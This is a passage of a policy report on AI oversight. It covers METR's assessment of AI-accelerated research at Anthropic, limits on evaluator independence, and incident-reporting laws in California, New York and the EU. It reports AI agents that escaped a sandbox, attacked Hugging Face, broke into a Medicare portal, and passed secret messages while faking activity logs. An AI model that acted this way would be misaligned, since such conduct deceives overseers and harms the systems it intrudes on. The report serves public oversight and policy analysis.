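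Developers usually get better models by using more computing power to train them, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. This is part of the case that AI was the main cause. In interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that AI now let them try many more ideas, which is a plausible way for AI to have caused the speedup. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view on how much of the speedup came from AI.

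Staff gave far higher estimates of their own productivity. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they reported on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this result as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were right, it would be compatible with METR's estimate for the company as a whole, because a researcher who can program an experiment in an hour still has to wait for the computers to run it, and the result may be useless.

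METR found that AI was mainly assisting human researchers and could not yet make very significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting this could happen soon, according to KSL. METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of significant ones. This is the most worrying finding in the assessment, because it suggests that nothing obvious would stop recursive self-improvement (RSI) from speeding up. It is also among the least certain. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and was not confident in its final view.

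### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material, but it could not publish that material. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk.

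METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, gave a longer defence on X, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, worsening the risks that concerned METR.

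The safety argument for the redaction is reasonable. If a change in training method is responsible for much of the speedup, publishing it could help every competitor accelerate. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to redact the same information. It alone decided what to redact, and nobody outside the company could tell how much of the redacted material was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable.

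Readers can still check some of METR's work by comparing the scores of Anthropic's released models with those of other developers' models, and by seeing how far the estimate moves under different assumptions. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But thezvi points out that, on the released models alone, a sceptic could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and has otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores count against that argument, but readers have to take those scores on trust. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

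METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Six weeks earlier, one of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had warned about this in a personal capacity. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that plans for outside evaluators to verify companies' claims were getting ahead of the science. Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an auditor can easily check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. If only a few people can see the evidence, other experts cannot challenge their methods or develop better ones.

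Others could check the full report without its being published. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read it. A government agency with secure facilities could also examine the report and publish only whether it agreed with METR. This would do little for the scientific debate that Cotra wants, but at least METR would not be the only check on such an important report.

### The August risk report

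METR's companion review covers the narrower question of whether Anthropic had told the public enough. In August Anthropic published a risk report on its models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's message at the time was that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

METR also read a private version. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote in it that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. KSL reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than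 two", and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate. The more serious problem was that the statement left out Anthropic's uncertainty. Readers would have thought the company was fairly sure it remained below the factor of two, when its own staff considered it plausible that they had passed it.

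METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for this risk. The public learned of METR's doubt only in November, nearly three months after the risk report, by which time Anthropic had trained newer models. Cotra went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, writing that, on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's scaling policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

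METR could not compel Anthropic to correct the report or to act as though it had crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish new safety and security measures and its own analysis of its speed, including where it stood against its scaling policy. Outside scrutiny therefore put pressure on Anthropic to explain itself, but the company still decided whether its threshold applied.

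### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic began admitting embedded evaluators while METR was finishing this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with a team from METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six evaluators received company computers, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

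McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement. METR has stronger publication rights as an embedded evaluator. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. CNA lists customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture among the protected categories.

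These terms should make it harder for Anthropic to remove evidence just because it is embarrassing. They may not make much difference to research like the November assessment, because METR's study was largely about computing power and training, and Anthropic says those details can be commercially sensitive. If the narrow categories cover most training details, the next assessment could have similar gaps, though METR could at least say whether it considered the gaps excessive.

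Other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which Infobae places alone at the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval before they publish. Organisations at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that outsiders have evaluated a model unless they also know whether those outsiders could have published an unfavourable result. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

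Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, called the team a pilot and predicted that it would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. He has seen auditors of large computer networks find problems in the areas they had time to examine and miss the rest. METR's earlier project supports his concern. The equivalent of two and a half people spent eleven weeks on essentially one question and were still considerably unsure of the answer, whereas the embedded team has to cover risks, incidents and safety practices across the company.

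OpenAI has promised similar access. METR's published work on OpenAI in 2026 includes the pilot exercise and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Both were temporary, and they are a poor substitute for evaluators who stay at the company and can notice a problem during training.

### Can the evaluators be independent?

CNA reports that some researchers and evaluators fear AI companies could have too much influence over outside reviews by restricting publication and controlling sensitive information. METR says it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. It does accept free use of models. METR's *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have provided access and tokens, the units developers use to measure and charge for model use. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. In the Anthropic assessment,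 it used the free tokens mostly to analyse data.

METR's dependence on Anthropic for free tokens is probably a smaller problem than its dependence on the company for access. METR could buy tokens or use another company's model, but it could not have studied Anthropic's unreleased models without Anthropic's consent. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Such criteria cannot remove the company's power to end a voluntary arrangement, so even an unpaid evaluator has some of the same incentive as a paid auditor to go easy on the company.

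The best evidence on how much such incentives matter comes from factories. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required many polluting plants to choose and pay private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator for two years on a randomised trial of 473 plants, of which 233 entered the new system and the rest kept the old one.

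In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians returned to some of the plants without warning and repeated the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were. Auditors could no longer win business by pleasing a plant, and they faced a real risk of being caught if they made up a reading.

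The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Their more honest audits also led plants to reduce their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old system.

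The trial is a strong argument against letting AI companies choose and pay their auditors, as they may under California's SB 813. The argument applies less to METR, which takes no fee, but Anthropic still invited the evaluators and decided what they could see. An evaluator who refuses payment also adopts only part of the treatment tested in Gujarat. The trial changed several things at once, so its main result does not show how much honesty came from the new method of payment and how much from random assignment or repeated measurements.

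METR's conduct is some direct evidence of its independence. It found fault with two of Anthropic's risk reports, and it published the second criticism in the same month that Anthropic planned to hold its first public share sale. METR's main finding, of rapid acceleration, is weaker evidence because it could suit both Anthropic's safety message and its share sale. Amodei had already argued that AI was speeding up its own development, and investors might well be pleased to hear that a company is progressing twice as fast as before.

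thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so the evidence appears to have changed their minds. That makes it less likely that they exaggerated the danger to confirm what they already believed, as critics who think METR and Anthropic belong to the same movement might expect. The two organizations could still share a blind spot. The trial in Gujarat offers little guidance on this because it dealt with money and selection rather than friendships or common beliefs.

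Repeated measurement would help with all of these concerns, but it is largely missing from the oversight of AI companies. A second team can measure the smoke from a chimney again. Judgements about whether a model is dangerous are harder to repeat, as Cotra's argument implies, but much of METR's work could be repeated. Another evaluator with the same access could recount the survey answers, recalculate the index and interview different staff. If Anthropic chose that evaluator too, the check would be weaker than the one in Gujarat, where the plants had no say in who repeated the measurements.

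## Which failures would companies have to disclose?

Evaluators who need a company's consent can report only on what they have agreed to examine. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the two evaluators also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI had investigated the attack or fixed its causes. A legal duty to report failures would not depend on such terms. California, New York and the European Union have each enacted one, but legislators wrote them mainly with deaths and disasters in mind. None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack or the Medicare break-in.

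| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable incident | Death, injury or catastrophe caused in certain ways; some deception by a model | Same as California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
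| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); in an emergency, a suitable authority | An office in the Department of Financial Services; in an emergency, a suitable authority | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Same as the AI Act |
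| What becomes public | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | When a company signs |

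### California and New York

Much of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do this in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

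The law then lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

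If a failure causes no death, no injury and no more than $1 billion of property damage, only the deception clause can apply. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York copied the four definitions almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two states' deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and a company might argue that it discovered the incident only when its internal review ended. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours either when the developer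 determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to have "a reasonable belief" that one has. New York's deadline could therefore pass before the review ended.

Both states keep the reports confidential and exempt them from public records laws. The California Legislature says releasing the details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Officials may pass a report to other parts of government, but neither law requires the developer or the state to warn any organisation whose systems a model has broken into, or other developers who might be making the same mistake.

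The duty to report applies to every developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the California and New York laws fine only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue for failing to report. In California, only the state attorney general can seek the fine, and New York's law gives private parties no right to sue over violations.

Large developers must also send the state a summary, every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A company may propose a different schedule, which New York's office has to approve; in California the company only has to communicate it in writing. These summaries could give officials some warning of trouble, but they describe the company's own view of its risks, so a company could leave out a break-in it considered unimportant.

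### The European Union

The AI Act's reporting duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones on the EU market. Their developers must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the harms in the table.

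This threshold is much lower than California's. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, and so is serious property damage well below $1 billion. Because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right, an incident in which a model exposes personal data might also be reportable. But the definition requires an actual harm or breach of law, so a near miss does not qualify.

The Act's phrase "without undue delay" is vague, but the code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of a model's weights. It has ten days to report a death and fifteen to report other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental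 rights. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and the deadlines apply even if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta has not, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's vaguer standard.

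### Hugging Face and Medicare

The next table applies each rule to the two incidents. It assumes that OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, when it connected its own investigation with the victim's. For the Medicare break-in, it uses 12 August as the discovery date, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by then.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
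| SB 53 (in force) | Not due, according to the state. If the deception clause applied, due to Cal OES by 4 August | Not due |
| RAISE Act (not yet in force) | Not due. The same facts in 2027 would raise the same doubt, with a deadline of 23 July | Not due, and probably not due on the same facts in 2027 |
| AI Act (in force; no fines before 2 August) | Unclear. If due, to the AI Office "without undue delay" | Probably not due |
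| Code of practice (OpenAI had signed) | Unclear. If due, to the AI Office by 25 July | Unclear but less likely. If due, to the AI Office by 17 August |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody has reported a death, an injury or catastrophic damage, so three of the four reporting categories do not apply.

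The deception clause is harder to dismiss. SB 53 excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, stating that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well the models could hack, and KQED reports that nobody had told them to leave the sandbox. Mission Local reports that the agents also left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like deceiving the people meant to monitor them.

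The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a bigger obstacle. To rely on the clause, the state would have to argue that a break-in at one technology company demonstrated a higher risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Somebody could make that argument about several hundred agents that attacked a company together without human direction, but Cal OES has not. Snow spoke two weeks before the detailed reports came out, and a spokesperson for his office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

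Even the date of discovery is open to dispute. On 4 July, OpenAI staff closed a hole the agents were using. If that counted as discovering a critical safety incident, the 15 days would have ended on 19 July, before OpenAI knew that Hugging Face was the victim.

The Medicare case is simpler, as California law does not appear to have required OpenAI to disclose it. The agent was researching medical spending, so the exclusion for evaluations would not have protected OpenAI. But the break-in caused no known injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI to get round its monitoring. Breaking into a foreign government's website and taking data does not by itself require a report. If it did, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the Australian agency.

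The Hugging Face attack might not be reportable in the EU, first because the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion might not cover the whole test. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the attack led to "serious harm to property" or to a breach of data protection law, which would depend on what the agents took and from whom. The code also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention them. It's unclear whether such a breach is reportable by itself or only if it also causes one of the harms in the Act.

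The Medicare break-in has a weaker connection with Europe. No one has reported that it disrupted critical infrastructure, and EU data protection law would not normally apply to an Australian agency's statistics. Reuters tied OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents in May. That incident, which Mission Local mentions in passing, may be a better test of the European rules.

KQED reports that OpenAI communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face, but doesn't specify which ones. OpenAI may therefore have told the AI Office without a clear obligation to do so. A company with no duty to report is still subject to other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

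### How many incidents have companies reported?

No authority appears to have published a count of reported incidents. Cal OES's reporting page for SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains how developers and the public can report incidents confidentially, but gives no figures. California's first yearly summary is due in 2027. New York has no reports because its law is not yet in force, and the AI Act does not require the Commission to release a total.

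California's summary may be hard to interpret when it appears. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the summary listed no incidents, readers could not tell whether nothing reportable had happened or companies had failed to report incidents. Cal OES may also have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep the summary anonymous, because there are very few frontier developers.

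The companies' own reviews seem to involve far larger numbers. MacCarthy and Beier take their figure of tens of thousands of failed experiments under investigation from an Axios report of 26 September. The total depends heavily on what counts as an incident, since Anthropic's search of its test records found only six break-ins.

### What newer proposals would add

Governor Gavin Newsom's administration recommended in November that California cut its deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expand the incidents that companies must report to government agencies, CalMatters reports. The state would also require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says licensed verification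 organisations would give regulators their findings unredacted. Officials could then learn of a failure from someone other than the company that caused it. The recommendations are not binding, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them until the legislature returned on 7 December.

A 48-hour deadline would have made no difference to either incident under the current definitions, so the definitions need to change first. OpenAI suggested a change in August, when it called for SB 53 to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". By serious incidents, it meant conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal at length.

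That wording would cover the Hugging Face attack. It might miss the Medicare break-in, because an agent that researches medical spending for a company's staff may be in neither training nor evaluation. A law would have to mention internal deployment to clearly cover it. The quoted text also requires companies to monitor their models but doesn't specify to whom they must report their findings. The text is still a considerable change for a company whose leadership opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier safety law.

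SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further in one respect by requiring developers to report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed. The listed incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the developer's controls. The first version of New York's RAISE Act used a similar definition, before legislators replaced it with California's narrower one. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That seems plausible, although the company could have disputed whether the attack increased the risk of a harm as large as the bill required.

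A definition based on increased risk is the main way to cover near misses, and it could have applied to the outage at OpenAI on 4 July. But if companies really have tens of thousands of failed experiments to examine, having to report every one within 48 hours would overwhelm a small state office, and companies might be able to hide a serious failure among thousands of trivial ones. A workable rule would probably require individual reports only when a model got past a control meant to contain it or reached a system it was not authorised to use. Companies could report totals for the rest.

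Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that early decisions, including how to sort incident reports, will affect how California manages AI risk for years. They defend SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws while trusting companies to manage their own risks. If the law is meant to collect evidence, its narrow definitions are a serious flaw, because the state's reporting system did not require companies to report the summer's break-ins, which were some of the best evidence available about how models behave when containment fails. Singer and colleagues also write that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

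Reports to the government would still not reach the public, whereas Amodei's November principles would require public disclosure of serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that already lets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others privately share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how they use it. Such an agreement ought to catch problems like the fault in one contractor's test environment that affected three of these companies.

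The California Legislature's concern about safety is a fair objection to immediate publication but a weaker reason for permanent secrecy. A detailed account of an attack could help someone repeat it before the victim fixes the weakness. A law could require a prompt confidential report to the government and the victim, followed by a public account after the fix.

### Whistleblowers

All these rules rely on a company to recognise an incident and report it. Whistleblower protection gives the authorities a second source, because employees may know about a failure that managers have missed, misclassified or hidden.

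SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. Employees are protected even if they are wrong, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe the information. If an employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made a report every month, and tell officers and directors about the reports every quarter.

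These protections are strong but cover few people. They apply to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A safety researcher would qualify, but an engineer who happened to notice strange network traffic might not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility, and the State Assembly's analysis confirms that legislators removed contractors from coverage.

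The law protects an employee's disclosure only if it goes to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or somebody in the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not list journalists, the public or the victim. This law would not have protected an OpenAI employee who warned Hugging Face or the Australian government directly.

California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves intact, fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency. It is less useful for failures that break no rule. If a near miss is not reportable, a company that keeps it secret does not violate SB 53, so an employee who reports it would have to suspect a violation of some other law to be protected.

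New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and independent contractors who report violations of law or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and former workers, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports of violations of the AI Act.

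CalMatters reports that the November recommendations would extend California's protections to contractors and former employees. SB 53's special protections do not cover staff at the contractor Irregular, who were among the people best placed to notice the fault in the company's test environment.

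## Does compulsory reporting of failures improve safety?

Extending these laws to cover the summer's break-ins would improve safety only if reporting led somebody to prevent later ones. Victims and other developers might learn from a reported failure and protect themselves, or a company might take more care because it knows customers, investors and officials will hear about its mistakes.

These effects call for different kinds of law. People describe their mistakes most fully when the report is confidential and nobody will punish them for it. Embarrassment works only if the report is public, and a penalty adds to its effect. A law that aims for both can undermine its own aims, because a company that expects a fine for what it reports has a reason to look less closely and write less down.

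### Confidential reports in aviation

American aviation is the usual example of learning without blame. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others to report hazards and near misses. It expected people to be more open if the regulator never saw their names, so the reports go to NASA instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA returns the slip with the reporter's name, normally keeps no copy, and deletes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA does not ask for the reports and may not use them to punish anyone, except for reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

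Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

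The system received about 400 reports a month at first, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the programme's staff have issued over 8,150 alerts to organisations that could correct a hazard, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. People evidently will report in large numbers when they feel safe doing so. It is much harder to say how many accidents this has prevented, because there is no comparable aviation system without it. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and a rise in their number could mean either more danger or more willingness to report.

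The American programme is voluntary, so it is better evidence for the value of immunity than of compulsion. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, describes an EU aviation regulation that makes some reports compulsory while protecting reporters from punishment and removing their identities from the reports. The paper recommends a similar approach for the AI Act.

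The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates serious accidents and publishes its findings. NTSB's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,436 investigative reports and 131 new safety recommendations in that year, but the board cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. In January 2025, a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Since 2008, the board had been recommending locator systems that would have shown the pilots where the other aircraft was, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’* (2026).

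AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) describes another warning, a very similar near miss in 2013, after which the FAA failed to move the helicopter route. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the NTSB blamed the collision partly on the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations. Even after the crash, the NTSB judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). Aviation had confidential reports, skilled investigators and published findings, but they did not prevent this crash because the regulator did not act on the warnings.

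### Compulsory notice of data breaches

Data-breach laws offer a more direct test of compulsory reporting. They require an organisation that loses people's personal data to tell those people. California's law came first, in 2003, and every US state had one by 2018. States adopted the laws at different times, so researchers can compare the change in identity theft after a state adopted its law with the change in states that did not yet have one.

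Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, made this comparison using consumers' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average. In an earlier version, they estimated a reduction of 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. They allowed for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

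The earlier version also suggests that the effect was small because customers did little with the information and companies recovered quickly from the publicity. Fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint took it up. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million from a breach involving over 47 million customer records, yet its quarterly profits were up 47% a year later. Stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones.

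Later work examines the laws' provisions separately. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted combination of other states whose identity-theft rate had followed the same path before adoption. The table gives his estimates.

| Provision | Average change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| A state's first breach law | −5.6% |
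| The organisation must tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| The organisation must tell credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Consumers must hear within a fixed time | −9.3% |
| Consumers may sue | −3.4% |
| The law covers encrypted data if the thief also has the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches unlikely to cause harm | +4.9% |

Reporting failures to a regulator seems to have done more good than letting consumers sue. This favours reporting to somebody with the expertise to use the information, although the figures cannot show how the regulators helped. The figures are also averages, and results differed greatly between states.

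A third study, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023), found that the laws reduced neither the number nor the size of breaches, and produced no longer-term fall in the misuse of data. As Romanosky and colleagues had pointed out, disclosure laws reveal breaches that companies would once have kept quiet, so breach counts can hide a real improvement. But the finding on misuse is harder to reconcile with the other two studies. Compulsory notice probably helped some victims protect themselves, though there is much less evidence that it made companies careful.

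Publicity has worked better in other industries. Restaurants became cleaner, and fewer people fell ill from their food, after the public could see their hygiene ratings, according to research by Jin and Leslie cited by Romanosky and colleagues. A diner who sees a bad rating can eat somewhere else. Hugging Face and the Australian government had no such choice about whose agents broke into their systems, and most of OpenAI's customers lost nothing. A frontier developer may therefore face less pressure from publicity than a restaurant does, unless investors or regulators apply it.

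### Where the comparison with AI fails

Reports of AI failures are hard to anonymise because there are so few developers. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of a great many, but almost any detailed account of an unusual AI failure would identify the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes that standardised reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough for each to contain several reports. For frontier models, the categories would have to be so broad that the reports would lose much of their value. NASA, by contrast, considers its reporters' narratives, with identifying details removed, an exceptionally rich source for research and training. Confidentiality in AI would have to depend mainly on restricting who may read a report and what they may do with it.

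AI companies may also fail to notice their failures. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it, whereas OpenAI's security team found the Medicare break-in only by reviewing old runs. If companies have to report only the failures they discover, those that don't look for failures have an advantage. Requiring companies to monitor their agents and search their records would remove most of that advantage.

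Outsiders can't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers run, includes cases such as a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. Users could see that failure, but they could not have seen an agent leave a company's sandbox. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that such databases also lack investigators like those who make aviation records detailed. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) warns of under-reporting in two databases that nobody is required to contribute to or has much incentive to.

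Disclosing the details of a failure can be dangerous. Unlike an account of a near collision between planes, an account of an AI agent's escape could help attackers and competitors. Fear of exposing trade secrets also discourages reporting, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites the difficulty of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. The paper suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to researchers who need to reproduce a failure, and to courts. Developers already redact what outside evaluators publish about them, but under a reporting law officials could at least read the unredacted version.

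### Lawsuits and trivial reports

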